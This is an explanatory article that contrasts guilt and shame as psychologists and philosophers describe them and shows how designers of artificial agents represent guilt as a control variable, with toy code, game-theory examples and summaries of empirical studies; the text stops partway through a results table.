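# Guilt and shame in artificial agents: how the two emotions are modelled and why designers separate them

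## What guilt, shame and a machine model of an emotion are

Guilt and shame are painful emotions that people feel about their own failings. Suppose someone hurts a friend with a cutting remark. A speaker who feels guilt thinks "I did a bad thing", keeps going back over the remark, feels sorry for the friend and wants to apologise. If the speaker feels shame instead, the thought is "I am bad". The speaker takes the remark as proof of being a bad friend, perhaps a bad person, feels small and worthless, and avoids the friend. Tangney, Youman and Stuewig use a case like this in *Proneness to Shame and Proneness to Guilt* to show how differently two people can react to the same event.

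Guilt is a negative judgement of a specific act, while shame is a negative judgement of the whole self. Tangney and colleagues trace this distinction, called the act-self criterion, to the psychologist Helen Block Lewis (1971). In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) borrow a shorter version from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which a person feels guilt for having told a lie and shame for being a liar.

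On this view, the two emotions differ in where the person puts the blame. Semaan (2025), in *Shame Withdraws, Guilt Corrects*, imagines a shopper who has vowed to buy only sustainable products and slips once. She feels guilty if she blames the slip on having been in too much of a hurry to check the label, but ashamed if she blames the same slip on being an irresponsible person.

Tangney and colleagues report that hardly any kind of event reliably produces only one of the two emotions. Lying, cheating, stealing and failing to help all appear in people's accounts of both guilt and shame. One widely used questionnaire therefore offers both reactions to each mishap it describes. In one item, you make a mistake at work and a coworker gets the blame. The guilt response is to feel unhappy and eager to correct the situation, and the shame response is to keep quiet and avoid the coworker. People rate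 how likely they are to react in each way, and they can rate both as likely. A designer who wants to build these emotions into a machine therefore needs more than a record of what happened to decide which one should follow.

Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018) call this criterion the mainstream view and argue against it in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*. *When style meets strategy* describes a newer approach in which guilt and shame overlap and depend on context.

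Since 2009, designers of artificial agents have used the act-self criterion to justify giving machines a variable for guilt and usually none for shame. Emotion Researcher's *The Functions of Guilt* argues that, for people, feeling bad about a particular behaviour can be helpful feedback, while feeling bad about oneself as a whole may be overwhelming and unhelpful. This reasoning may not apply to machines, because a program has no self-esteem unless somebody builds it in.

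### Where guilt and shame sit among the moral emotions

Haidt (2003), in *The Moral Emotions*, defines moral emotions as those linked to the welfare of society, or at least of people other than the one who feels them. An emotion is a better example of the type the more easily it arises when one has no personal stake, and the more it moves people to help others or uphold the social order. Haidt sorts the main ones into four families:

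- other-condemning: contempt, anger and disgust
- self-conscious: shame, embarrassment and guilt
- other-suffering: compassion
- other-praising: gratitude and elevation (the uplift people feel on seeing someone else's goodness)

The first two families are linked. Once people react to rule-breakers with contempt, anger and disgust, everyone has a reason to watch their own conduct, and the self-conscious emotions help them do so.

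Guilt, a self-conscious emotion, typically arises when people believe they have harmed or distressed someone, especially someone close to them, and it is strongest when the harm threatens the relationship. It leads them to confess, apologise and make up for what they did, which psychologists call reparative action. Shame, at least in Western societies, arises when people feel that something is wrong with their core self, and they may feel they have fallen short in morality, looks or competence. Ashamed people want to hide or disappear, and they find it harder to move and speak.

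Haidt rates guilt as the most helpful of the three emotions because it alone directly motivates helping. He also sees value in shame. It too makes people conform to rules, and people who look ashamed show that they recognise their violation, which lowers their risk of further punishment.

Which emotions belong to this family also varies by culture. Most Asian cultures do not have separate words for shame and embarrassment. In Dusun Baguk, in Indonesia, people use the word *malu* both for what they feel after breaking a norm and for what they feel in the presence of someone of high rank. The second use involves no failing, so the act-self criterion, which ties shame to the thought "I am bad", describes a fairly Western kind of shame.

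In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin lists all four families and argues that robots need moral emotions to behave morally. Guilt was the first of these emotions that Arkin's laboratory built.

### How a program models an emotion

Most computer models of emotion start from appraisal, the judgement of a situation that triggers an emotion. A person weighs an event against what they believe and want, judging how bad it is, how likely it was, who is to blame and whether anything can be done. Different judgements produce different emotions. In *Computational Models of Emotion*, Marsella, Gratch and Petta divide these models into parts that a programmer can build and test separately. One part turns the situation into a few appraisal values. Others turn those values into an emotion of a certain strength, and the emotion into a change in behaviour. The new behaviour alters the situation, which the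 model then appraises again.

Writing a theory as code also forces its author to fill in gaps, because a programmer has to specify every step. For example, Marsella and colleagues point out that appraisal theories often make blame a key ingredient without explaining how a person arrives at it.

A minimal model of guilt needs a trigger, a stored quantity, a rule for how the quantity grows and fades, and an effect on what the agent does. Five lines are enough:

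```
guilt = 0
after each action:
    if the action broke a rule: guilt = guilt + harm done
    otherwise: guilt = guilt / 2
    if guilt >= 3: apologise and block the offending action
```

The test for a broken rule is the appraisal in its crudest form. The variable `guilt` is a control variable, a stored quantity that a program updates and uses to change what the agent may or will do. The guilt threshold, the level at which behaviour changes, is 3.

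Suppose a cutting remark counts as 2 units of harm. After one remark, the agent's guilt is 2 and nothing happens. A harmless action halves it to 1, a second remark raises it to 3, and the agent apologises and can no longer make such remarks. If the agent instead makes a remark only every third turn, its guilt after successive remarks is 2, then 2.5, then about 2.63. It levels off just below 2.67, so the agent never apologises and keeps insulting people forever.

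The trouble comes from the decay rule, and designers handle decay in different ways. Some of the models that Marsella and colleagues review let the emotional state drift back to a resting level, much as the toy program does. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe an ethical adaptor, a robot component that restricts the use of weapons after unexpected harm. During a mission, its guilt level can only rise unless an operator intervenes. In Cimpeanu and colleagues' model, guilt rises by 1 for each act that the agent counts as wrong, and the agent must accept a penalty to lower it.

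A model of guilt also needs a way to determine what counts as wrong. In ALMA, a toolkit for building emotional characters, the developer writes the appraisals by hand, for example that Valerie should find it undesirable if Sven attacks her. Other systems compute whether an event threatens one of the agent's goals. The toy program takes ALMA's approach, so its guilt can be no better than the programmer's rules and estimates of harm.

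The arithmetic doesn't make the variable guilt, since the program would run exactly the same if the variable were renamed `shame`. If anything justifies the name, it is what raises the number and what the number then does. Here, breaking a particular rule raises it, and the result is an apology and a block on one kind of action, which fits the act-self criterion's account of guilt. A program for shame might instead keep a single rating of the agent as a whole, lower it after any failure, including plain incompetence, and make the agent withdraw from others when the rating fell too far.

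### Acting under guilt, expressing it and feeling it

A machine acts under guilt when a guilt variable changes what it does. One example is the toy agent's block on cutting remarks, which would work even if nobody else knew about it.

An agent can express guilt to others, by an apology or a pained face, without having a guilt variable. Marsella and colleagues describe a family of models that choose emotional displays only for their effect on the user, with no emotional state behind them. Cosmo, a tutoring program, applauds a student because showing admiration serves its teaching goals. A designer could produce a guilty face in the same way, and might want to because displays of guilt can bring about reconciliation after a wrong. Arkin cites a 2009 experiment by De Melo, Zheng and Gratch as evidence that people can discern moral emotions in robot-like avatars and that these emotions improve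 the interaction.

Expressing an emotion and acting on it also differ in what they can repair. Marsella and colleagues compare a robot that only looks afraid when its battery runs low with one that goes to find power. The frightened look helps only if someone notices it and plugs the robot in. An apology likewise depends on the person who receives it, whereas a block on the harmful action takes effect however anyone responds.

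To feel guilt, a machine would also have to undergo something unpleasant. Designers of artificial guilt generally claim that their agents act under guilt or express it, not that they feel it. Arkin and colleagues, for example, explain in a footnote that "guilt" refers to the value of a variable and does not imply that the robot has "any internal sense of guilt as a human might".

Other writers use words more loosely. Cimpeanu and colleagues write of agents "suffering guilt", but in the simulation the program subtracts a number from the agent's score. A journal published a version of this work as *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2025). A press item listed as Teesside University's *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* (2025), which rightly puts "feel" in quotation marks, compared the agents to characters in the computer game *The Sims*, but "much, much simpler".

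### The Prisoner's Dilemma

To study guilt in simulated agents, researchers need a wrong that a computer can detect and score. Many use the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect (let the other player down for personal gain). The table shows the points one player receives in a round, using values from one of Cimpeanu and colleagues' analyses.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
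|---|---|---|
| **The player cooperates** | 1 (reward, *R*) | −1 (sucker's payoff, *S*) |
| **The player defects** | 2 (temptation, *T*) | 0 (punishment, *P*) |

One way to read these numbers is that a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. If both cooperate, each loses 1 and receives 2, for a net gain of 1. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the other receives 2 without losing any.

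Defecting is always the better choice in a single round. Against a cooperator it earns 2 instead of 1, and against a defector it earns 0 instead of −1. Yet if both players defect, they each get 0, when they could have each got 1 by cooperating. Any game with payoffs in the order *T* > *R* > *P* > *S* has this structure.

Cooperation is more likely when the same two players meet repeatedly, because each can respond to what the other did before. Researchers call this the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. The iterated game also requires that 2*R* be greater than *T* + *S*, so that players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. With the values in the table, two players who always cooperate earn 10 points each over ten rounds, two who take turns exploiting each other earn 5 each, and two who always defect earn nothing.

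Guilt enters the game as a penalty for defecting. Suppose an agent loses 1.5 points to guilt whenever it defects. Defecting against a cooperator now earns it 0.5, less than the 1 it would get by cooperating, and defecting against a defector earns it −1.5, less than the −1 it would get by cooperating. Any guilt penalty above 1 point, the amount an agent gives up by cooperating, makes cooperation the better choice in every round. But the agent also keeps cooperating with an opponent that has no such penalty and always defects, so it loses 1 point each round while the opponent gains 2.

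## How philosophers and psychologists draw the line between guilt and shame

Under the act-self criterion, which ties guilt to an act and shame to the whole self, a points penalty for defecting resembles guilt because it applies to one act, regardless of the agent's other traits. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several other criteria, and each would require a program to store different information.

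### The act-self criterion

Helen Block Lewis introduced the criterion that guilt is a negative judgment of an act and shame a negative judgment of the self in *Shame and Guilt in Neurosis* (1971). *The Influence of Negative Feedback and Social Rank on Feelings of Shame* illustrates this by shifting the stress in one sentence, from "I did *that* wrong" for guilt to "*I* did that wrong" for shame.

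This criterion doesn't explain why someone would stress one word rather than the other. Tracy and Robins (2004) answer with a sequence of appraisals in *Putting the Self Into Self-Conscious Emotions*. People must first turn their attention to themselves. They must then judge that the event matters to their goals for who they are or want to be, that it conflicts with those goals, and that something about them caused it. If they blame an outside cause, they may feel angry instead. Guilt and shame arise in the same way up to this point.

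Guilt and shame also depend on two further judgements about the cause: whether it is stable (lasting) or unstable, and whether it is global (about the person as a whole) or specific. People feel guilt when they see the cause as unstable and specific, and shame when they see it as stable and global. A student who fails a maths exam feels guilty if she blames not studying enough for it, but ashamed if she blames being unintelligent. A man who cheats on his girlfriend feels guilty if he puts it down to a single lapse, but ashamed if he thinks he is generally incapable of being a good boyfriend.

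This has experimental support. Tracy and Robins cite a 1994 study by Niedenthal and colleagues, who asked people to imagine a mishap and say how it might have gone differently. Some had to change something about themselves ("If only I were a better friend") and others had to change something they had done ("If only I had not flirted with his date"). The first group reported more shame and less guilt. *Appraisal Antecedents of Shame and Guilt* reports four more studies that fit the model. People who blamed failure on lasting causes beyond their control tended towards shame, and those who blamed changeable causes within their control tended towards guilt. But the evidence is weaker for guilt than for shame. A 1992 study by Tangney's group found that shame-prone people blame global causes, but no matching link between guilt and specific causes.

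The model also predicts no emotion when a cause is stable but specific, such as the permanent lack of talent for maths that the student might blame. Tracy and Robins accept that stability and globality are independent in theory, though they usually go together in everyday life. *Pride*, a textbook chapter, presents the model as a flowchart with a single question, whether the cause is stable and global, and "no" leads to guilt. A program that copied the flowchart would therefore make the student feel guilty for lacking talent.

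### The public-private criterion

An older view is that shame responds to other people's disapproval and guilt to one's own conscience. The anthropologist Ruth Benedict wrote in 1946 that shame "requires an audience or at least a man's fantasy of an audience". Deonna and Teroni quote this line in *Shame's Guilt Disproved* and reject it.

The evidence is mostly against separating shame from guilt by whether the behaviour is public or private. According to *Proneness to Shame and Proneness to Guilt*, when people described times they had felt shame or guilt, others had known about their behaviour equally often for both emotions. In another study, failures in achievement and personal matters were more likely to bring shame than guilt, although they are more private than failures in families and relationships.

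Researchers disagree about what studies by Smith and colleagues (2002) showed. *Proneness to Shame and Proneness to Guilt* cites them as evidence that public exposure is no more likely to cause shame than guilt, whereas Miceli and Castelfranchi cite them as linking exposure more closely to shame. Deonna and Teroni conclude from them that an audience makes shame more painful. Benedict's claim requires an audience to be necessary for shame, which it isn't on any of these readings.

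### Inadequacy and harmfulness

Miceli and Castelfranchi think that shame and guilt involve different negative judgments of oneself. People feel ashamed when they see themselves as inadequate, lacking something that their ideal self would have. They feel guilty when they see themselves as harmful and responsible for the harm, which requires believing that they caused it and either meant to or could have prevented it. People can therefore be ashamed of a disability, but they can't feel guilty about it unless they think they should have done something to improve it.

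Miceli and Castelfranchi reject both halves of the act-self criterion. They argue that people can feel guilty about being selfish or lazy, not only about a selfish act, if they believe they could change and haven't tried. People can also be ashamed of one defect without condemning their whole self. Even Tangney, writing with Tracy in 2012, accepted that most everyday errors do not warrant condemning the whole self.

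Defenders of the act-self criterion reply that someone who feels guilty about being selfish is feeling guilt fused with shame. Miceli and Castelfranchi think shame need not be involved, because the person is still thinking about harm they could have prevented. Both sides agree on what the person thinks but disagree about what to call it. The case still matters to designers, because a program that records only acts cannot represent a harmful trait.

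Miceli and Castelfranchi also distrust some of the evidence for the act-self criterion. Many studies use the questionnaire with the item about the blamed coworker, and its answer options already assume the distinction. People with high guilt scores tended to make amends, but the scores had little or no relation to how guilty people felt. This objection is weaker against Niedenthal's experiment, which changed what people thought about and then recorded how much guilt and shame they reported.

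### Norms and values

*In Defense of Shame* (Deonna, Rodogno and Teroni, 2012) argues against two "dogmas": that shame is essentially social, and that it is morally bad. It argues that guilt concerns norms and shame concerns values. A person either keeps or breaks a norm, such as the rule against lying, but can live up to a value, such as honesty, to varying degrees.

Deonna and Teroni think people feel ashamed when they see one of their traits or actions as the very opposite of a value they hold, and as showing that they can't live up to that value even minimally. This explains why shame hurts so much without treating it as a judgement of the whole person. The account also covers a wide range of cases. In *The self of shame*, they mention shame at being seen doing something private, shame about an ugly nose and shame about dishonesty.

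*In Defense of Shame* argues that shame is morally defensible because people can only be ashamed of failing a value if they still care about it. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* also reports its arguments that shame can lead people to reform and that the prospect of shame can stop them from acting badly. But the moral worth of shame depends on the values behind it, and people can be ashamed of failing to meet cruel or trivial standards.

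Miceli and Castelfranchi agree that shame has an undeserved bad name, yet they call it nonmoral because they reserve "moral" for judgements about things people are responsible for. They think an ashamed person dislikes something they see in themselves, even a moral fault, much as they might dislike their own face, without considering whether they are responsible for it. Teroni and Bruun (2011), in *Shame, Guilt and Morality*, reject the argument that guilt is the more moral emotion because of its ties to responsibility. Part of this dispute is therefore about the meaning of "moral" rather than about shame.

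### Guilt without fault

People who survive a disaster in which others died often feel guilty, even when they did nothing wrong. This is a problem for the act-self criterion, because there seems to be no act to condemn. Brookes, in *Shame vs. Guilt*, quotes Tangney and colleagues' reply that survivors have an exaggerated or distorted sense of responsibility. They believe they did something wrong, and a mistaken appraisal can still trigger an emotion.

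But many survivors say their guilt is illogical and still feel responsible. Miceli and Castelfranchi suggest two explanations. Hindsight makes people overestimate what they could have foreseen and controlled, so survivors may reproach themselves for not trying to save others. Or they may feel guilty about being glad to be alive. If they think one person's luck comes at another's expense, being glad they survived can feel like being glad that someone else died.

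Similarly, people who receive more than their fair share at someone else's expense may feel guilty even though they did nothing to cause it. Miceli and Castelfranchi reply that these people are responsible for keeping the extra share.

These explanations make it hard to say what would count against the theory, because with enough ingenuity one can find an omission or an unworthy feeling behind almost any case of guilt. Miceli and Castelfranchi do allow that a first pang of guilt may need only the belief that one caused harm. A careful driver who hits a pedestrian might feel that pang at once and lose it after learning that nobody could have avoided the accident.

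The other criteria explain survivor guilt less well. It fits the public-private criterion, since survivors judge themselves privately, but the criterion doesn't explain why they judge themselves badly. If guilt concerns norms, survivors would have to believe that they broke one, such as a rule against leaving others behind.

### Shame over a single act

In *Review Article: Defending Shame*, FitzGerald describes bringing a dried fruit mix to the office. When a colleague asked where it came from, she was embarrassed to say a discount supermarket, so she named a more expensive one. After telling her partner about the lie, she felt awful about what it revealed about her.

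A defender of the act-self criterion can say that FitzGerald took the lie as evidence about herself and condemned herself for it. But she didn't need to think she was bad in general. On Deonna, Rodogno and Teroni's account, the lie showed that she had failed to live up to one value, standing up for her beliefs under social pressure.

Miceli and Castelfranchi give the example of a soldier who tries to flee a battle. She feels guilty if she thinks about the wrong she has done, and ashamed if she thinks about the brave soldier she wanted to be. Even if she is ashamed, she may still see herself as a considerate friend and a loving parent.

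Loosening the act-self criterion to fit such cases would weaken the distinction between shame and guilt. Deem and Ramsey (2016), in *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt*, describe shame as directed at the whole self or at an aspect of it that the person dislikes. If shame can be about one aspect, the contrast between global and specific causes no longer separates it from guilt, and only the stability of the causes can distinguish the two. Miceli and Castelfranchi reject that criterion too, since the ashamed soldier may believe she can become braver.

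Brookes argues that guilt is a kind of shame, the kind people feel about wrongdoing. On this view, someone who did a bad thing must be the sort of person who could do it, and someone who says "that wasn't really me" hasn't yet accepted responsibility. Brookes also argues that if guilt were only about the act, apologising could never properly relieve it, because an apology can't change the past and confirms that the act was wrong. Brookes thinks apology relieves guilt because it repairs the wrongdoer's standing as a person.

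One reply could draw on the philosopher Gabriele Taylor, whom Brookes quotes. Taylor links guilt to the thought that some repayment is due. A borrower who repays a loan no longer owes anything, even though they did borrow the money. In the same way, guilt could be about an act and still end when the person has made amends.

### Shame with no audience

Someone may feel ashamed of being ungenerous to a friend, or of spending too little time with their children, even when nobody else has noticed. Deonna and Teroni add that people can be ashamed of something that everyone around them would praise.

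Defenders of the public-private criterion can say that people who feel ashamed when alone imagine an audience. Deonna and Teroni reply that these people should then be able to say who is watching, and often they can't. Miceli and Castelfranchi similarly argue that people can be certain nobody will ever find out and still be ashamed, because they are watching themselves. The other criteria allow for solitary shame because none requires an audience.

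Shame over a standard that one rejects is a harder case for those criteria. People mocked as outsiders may feel ashamed even though they think the mockery is wrong. Deonna and Teroni reply that the mockery threatens something else these people value, such as belonging to the group. Miceli and Castelfranchi hold instead that people who don't share others' bad opinion of them feel embarrassment, fear or resentment rather than shame.

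FitzGerald finds the first reply too simple. In the office, she seemed briefly to value what her colleagues valued, but she rejected it again at home. Taylor calls this "false shame", in which a person briefly adopts a standard that isn't their own. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also objects that adults who are learning new values may rightly feel ashamed before they fully understand them. So although shame doesn't need an audience, other people can sometimes supply the standard.

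Teroni and Deonna (2008), in *Differentiating shame from guilt*, try to reconcile several of these views. They argue that the rival criteria describe different dimensions of the emotions, and that some define shame while others describe what usually comes with it. A programmer has to decide which of these accompanying features to build, because they won't appear unplanned as they do in people.

### What a program would have to store

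Each criterion calls for different data:

| Criterion | To represent guilt | To represent shame |
|---|---|---|
| Act-self | A record of acts and their likely causes | A rating of the whole agent |
| Public-private | The agent's own rules and whether it has kept them | An estimate of others' opinions of the agent |
| Inadequacy and harmfulness | Harmful acts and traits, their victims, and whether the agent could have prevented the harm | An ideal and how far the agent falls short of it |
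| Norms and values | A list of norms and which ones the agent has broken | The agent's values, each with a minimum standard |

The toy program described earlier adds up the harm from cutting remarks and stores only the total, so it can determine when to apologise but not to whom. A fuller program would record each act, the victim's name and whether the agent has made amends.

*A cognitive model of moral and nonmoral self-criticism*, which adopts Miceli and Castelfranchi's definitions, distinguishes altruistic guilt from deontological guilt. Altruistic guilt is about harming or neglecting someone, while deontological guilt is about breaking a moral norm one has adopted. Deontological guilt can arise even when nobody was hurt.

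To apply Tracy and Robins's model, a program would need a history of its failures. Repeated failure at one task suggests a stable cause, and failure at many tasks suggests a global one. A program that models public shame would have to infer people's opinions of it from how they react, and it could lower its shame by hiding its mistakes. Castelfranchi's work includes a formal logic of guilt and shame, which requires exact definitions of their components.

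An example with invented numbers shows why designers tend to prefer a record of acts. An office assistant program has ten skills, including translation, and rates itself 0.8 out of 1 on each. It works unsupervised on any task for which its rating is at least 0.7. Then it botches a translation.

- **Act-indexed update:** The program takes 0.2 off its translation rating, which falls to 0.6. It now asks for help with translations and carries on with the other nine tasks as before.
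- **Global update:** The program spreads the same 0.2 across all ten skills, so each rating falls to 0.78. It keeps translating unsupervised, and nothing in the ratings shows which skill to fix. After six such failures, every rating is 0.68, and the program stops working alone on anything, including the nine tasks it does well.

After the first failure, the average rating is 0.78 in both versions, but only the act-indexed version keeps the useful information. *Integrating Guilt and Shame into the Self-Concept* similarly argues that people can presumably change a particular behaviour more easily than their whole character.

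The example assumes that only one skill is at fault. If all ten skills depended on the same faulty component, such as a routine that misreads dates, the global verdict would be more accurate. The act-indexed program might have to fail at each task before it corrected all ten ratings.

The global rating also represents shame only under the act-self criterion. On Miceli and Castelfranchi's account, the program could have an ideal rating of 0.9 for translation alone. After the act-indexed update, its translation rating would be 0.3 below that ideal, and this "shame" would identify the weak skill as clearly as guilt does. The example therefore gives designers a reason to avoid global ratings, but those who accept a narrower account of shame would need another reason to leave shame out.

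## Studies of people: whether guilt leads to repair and shame to withdrawal

A designer who wants a machine to repair harm may also have reason to leave out shame, if guilt makes people repair the harm they caused and shame makes them hide from it. Several studies support this contrast. Other studies found that ashamed people also try to put things right when they can, and that guilty people sometimes make amends at someone else's expense.

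### The evidence in favour of guilt

Robot designers later cited a review by Tangney, Stuewig and Mashek (2007), *Moral Emotions and Moral Behavior*, which argues from five lines of research that guilt is the more useful emotion:

- Guilty people tend to make amends, while ashamed people tend to deny what they did or escape.
- Guilt goes with empathy for the victim, while shame draws attention to one's own distress.
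- People prone to shame are more likely to handle anger destructively.
- They also report more psychological symptoms, such as depression.
- People prone to guilt do fewer risky and illegal things.

Experiments by Niedenthal, Tangney and Gavanski (1994) suggest why guilt might lead to repair. People thinking about a guilty experience tended to think "if only I hadn't", while those thinking about a shameful one tended to think "if only I weren't". Someone who regrets a particular act already knows what to do differently next time, but someone who regrets being a certain kind of person may not. The experiments recorded only thoughts and feelings, so they can't show whether anyone made amends.

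Tangney's group studied actual behaviour by following about 380 children from the age of ten or eleven until they were young adults. The guilt-prone children later had less trouble with drugs and the law, while the shame-prone children had more trouble with drugs and at school. Because the children's emotional habits came before the behaviour, the later trouble can't have caused them, but something else, such as a difficult home, could have caused both.

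People prone to guilt or shame are often prone to both, so researchers commonly remove the overlap statistically. The guilt that remains is sometimes called "shame-free guilt", and many of the most favourable findings on guilt are about this remainder. Because people often feel both emotions at once, these findings may overstate the benefits of guilt as people usually experience it. A designer, however, can build an agent with one emotion and not the other.

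### Released jail inmates

In *Two Faces of Shame*, Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez (2014) followed jail inmates after their release, whereas many earlier studies of shame and guilt had asked students about their past misdeeds. They questioned 476 inmates soon after the inmates entered jail about their proneness to guilt, their proneness to shame and their habit of blaming other people or circumstances. A year after release, the researchers interviewed 332 of them about arrests and crimes, and they obtained official arrest records for 446. Two out of three people released from US jails are behind bars again within three years, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *After Committing a Crime, Guilt and Shame Predict Re-Offense*.

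Guilt-prone inmates were less likely to reoffend. Shame-proneness by itself did not predict reoffending, but it had two opposite effects. Shame-prone inmates were more likely to blame others, and inmates who blamed others were more likely to reoffend. But among inmates who blamed others equally, the more shame-prone ones reoffended less.

This pattern came mainly from the questionnaire items about wanting to hide. Withdrawal, which critics hold against shame, therefore seems to have had a benefit. Pacific Standard's *Can Shame Predict Whether a Released Felon Will Reoffend?* quotes two explanations from the researchers, neither of which the study tested. Shame-prone people may keep away from everyone after release, including friends who commit crimes. Or they may use the time alone to think, and imagine how ashamed they would be to go back to jail.

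The claim that shame restrains people also needs more support. *Assessing Jail Inmates' Proneness To Shame and Guilt* compared inmates' scores with measures such as criminal history and risk of violence. It found that guilt-proneness seemed protective but found no sign that shame-proneness restrained inmates. *Two Faces of Shame* found a restraining effect only after the researchers had separated shame from blaming others.

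Cohen and colleagues (2011) linked restraint to a different part of shame. Their questionnaire, presented in *Introducing the GASP Scale*, scores two shame reactions separately: judging oneself to be a bad person and wanting to withdraw. The two scores were only weakly related. People who tended to judge themselves badly made fewer unethical decisions, but people who tended to withdraw did not. This result may be compatible with the earlier one, since staying at home removes many chances to commit a crime but doesn't make people more honest.

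Researchers also disagree about why shame goes with anger. The usual explanation is that ashamed people escape self-blame by shifting responsibility to someone else. Miceli and Castelfranchi think the anger is more primitive. They argue that a blow to self-esteem can make people angry at whoever caused it, without any thought about responsibility, and they point to evidence that the anger accompanies the urge to withdraw but not the negative judgement of oneself. If they are right, persuading an ashamed person to accept responsibility may not remove the anger.

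The inmate study is good evidence that guilt-prone people behave better, because the outcome included official arrest records. But avoiding another arrest is not reparative action, since a released inmate can do it without ever apologising to a victim or paying anything back.

### When repair is possible

Amodio, Devine and Harmon-Jones (2007) argue in *A Dynamic Model of Guilt* that guilt first makes people hold back, and drives them towards repair only when they have a chance to make it.

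In one study, White American students looked at faces of different races while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers then falsely told them that their brains had reacted negatively to Black faces. The students felt guilty, and the guiltier they felt, the less activity they showed on the left side of the frontal cortex. The researchers used activity there as a sign of the motivation to approach things. Later, the students rated how much they wanted to read various magazine articles, some of which were about reducing prejudice. The guiltier students were more interested in those articles, and this interest was associated with more activity on the left side.

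On this evidence, guilt doesn't always push people towards repair. Someone who observed a guilty person before they had a chance to repair the harm might see only hesitation and mistake it for the withdrawal that psychologists expect from shame. However, the students' "repair" was wanting to read about their own prejudice, which gave nothing to anyone they had harmed. The toy program described earlier has no waiting stage, because it apologises at the same moment as it blocks the offending action.

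People who feel guilty and have no chance to make amends may punish themselves. Nelissen and Zeelenberg (2009) called this the "Dobby effect", after the house-elf in *Harry Potter* who hurts himself whenever he disobeys. In one study, people who imagined a guilt-inducing situation denied themselves pleasures, and in another, guilty participants imposed penalties on themselves. They did so only when they couldn't compensate the victim. Self-punishment leaves the guilty person worse off without helping the victim, though it may show others that the person is sorry.

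Pain may not relieve guilt. *Guilt is effectively induced by a written auto-biographical essay* describes an experiment in which healthy people wrote about something they felt guilty about and then received painful stimulation. Writing the essay made them feel guilty, but the pain did not reduce their guilt.

Leach and Cidam's (2015) meta-analysis, *When Is Shame Linked to Constructive Approach Orientation?*, combined 90 samples with more than 12,000 people in total and found that the possibility of repair matters for shame too. Ashamed people tended to do constructive things, such as helping others or trying to improve, when they could repair the failure or the damage to their reputation, but not when repair was difficult. This is probably the strongest evidence against saying simply that shame leads to withdrawal, because it comes from many studies. It also explains why earlier studies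 disagreed, since ashamed people mostly retreat when a study gives them no way to recover.

In *Restore and Protect Motivations Following Shame*, De Hooge, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2010) argue that shame damages people's view of themselves and motivates them both to restore it and to protect it from further damage. A student who does badly in a presentation might therefore volunteer for another one, or avoid presentations if she thinks a second attempt is impossible or too risky. In their experiments, ashamed people did seek new chances to perform, but less so when restoring their self-image looked hard or risky.

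The aim is to restore the self, though, so the victim benefits only if helping the victim serves that aim. A surgeon ashamed of a botched operation might practise until her technique is excellent and never contact the patient. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Not So Ugly After All* (2008), fits this reading. Shame made people more cooperative when it was relevant to the decision they faced, for example because their partner knew about their failure, but shame from an unrelated event did not.

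### Repair at someone else's expense

Guilt can lead people to compensate a victim at a third person's expense, but most experiments cannot detect this. In a typical experiment, a guilty person divides money between themselves and the victim, so any extra money for the victim comes out of the guilty person's share. In *What Is Moral About Guilt?*, De Hooge, Nelissen, Breugelmans and Zeelenberg (2011) added a third person. Guilty participants gave more to the victim than people who felt no guilt, but they took the extra money from the third person's share and kept about as much for themselves.

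In an invented example, someone has 30 coins to divide and would normally give 10 to each of three people, including themselves. After wronging one of the others, they might keep 10, give the victim 14 and leave the bystander with 6. The victim does gain 4 coins, and in a two-person experiment this would look like generosity, but the coins came from the bystander rather than the person who did the wrong.

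This result limits the claim that guilt is good for everyone, since guilt directs attention to one victim and may reduce concern for others. A machine could have the same flaw if compensating a victim lowers its guilt variable and nothing in the program counts losses to other people. The program would then treat compensation taken from someone else the same as compensation from its own resources, unless the designer added a separate rule to distinguish them.

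### Shame and the opinions of others

If shame doesn't exist mainly to repair harm, it may serve to protect people from being devalued by others, as one account proposes. People are devalued when others come to see them as less worth helping or associating with.

In *Shame Closely Tracks the Threat of Devaluation by Others*, Sznycer and colleagues (2016) compared shame with other people's judgments in the United States, India and Israel. One group imagined themselves in various discreditable situations and rated how ashamed they would feel. A second group, who never met the first, rated how badly they would think of someone in those situations. The two sets of ratings matched closely in every country, with more shame in the situations that others judged more harshly.

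Shame therefore reflects other people's standards fairly accurately, which is evidence against treating it simply as an irrational attack on the self. But the participants only imagined the situations, and the study doesn't show what ashamed people do next.

Sznycer (2019) concludes that shame and guilt are separate adaptations and that shame is not a diseased version of guilt. On this view, guilt corrects a tendency to value other people too little, and the remedy is to help the person one has harmed. Shame responds to a threat to reputation, which people can reduce by being generous, hiding what they did or attacking whoever found out. Repair is one of these options, so the theory implies that shame will sometimes lead to it, in line with Leach and Cidam.

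The theory also predicts that the strength of guilt will depend more on how badly the victim fared, and the strength of shame more on how badly the event reflects on the person responsible.

### An experiment with electric shocks

Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested that prediction in *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* by measuring both emotions in response to the same events. They recruited 49 students in Beijing and analysed data from 42 of them.

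Each student met three other players and then lay in a brain scanner. In every round, the four players judged separately whether a picture contained more or fewer than 20 dots. If any of them got it wrong, a fifth person, the receiver, was due to get an electric shock at one of four strengths. The students had already felt all four strengths. They then saw how strong the shock was, whether their own answer was wrong and how many of the others were wrong. Finally, they divided 10 tokens, worth 5 yuan in total, between themselves and the receiver.

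The researchers had staged almost all of this. The other players worked for them, the receiver did not exist, and every picture contained exactly 20 dots, so neither answer was right. When the researchers interviewed the students afterwards, none expressed any doubt.

The deception let the researchers vary harm and responsibility independently. Harm was the strength of the shock. Responsibility was highest when the student alone had made a mistake and lowest when all four players had. Each factor had four levels, and each student went through all 16 combinations four times. In another 48 rounds, the researchers told the students they had answered correctly. After the game, the students saw the 16 combinations again and rated from 0 to 10 how guilty and how ashamed each had made them feel.

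Harm and responsibility each increased both emotions, but by different amounts:

| Increase of one level in | Change in guilt | Change in shame |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | +0.74 | +0.23 |
| Responsibility | +0.57 | +0.93 |

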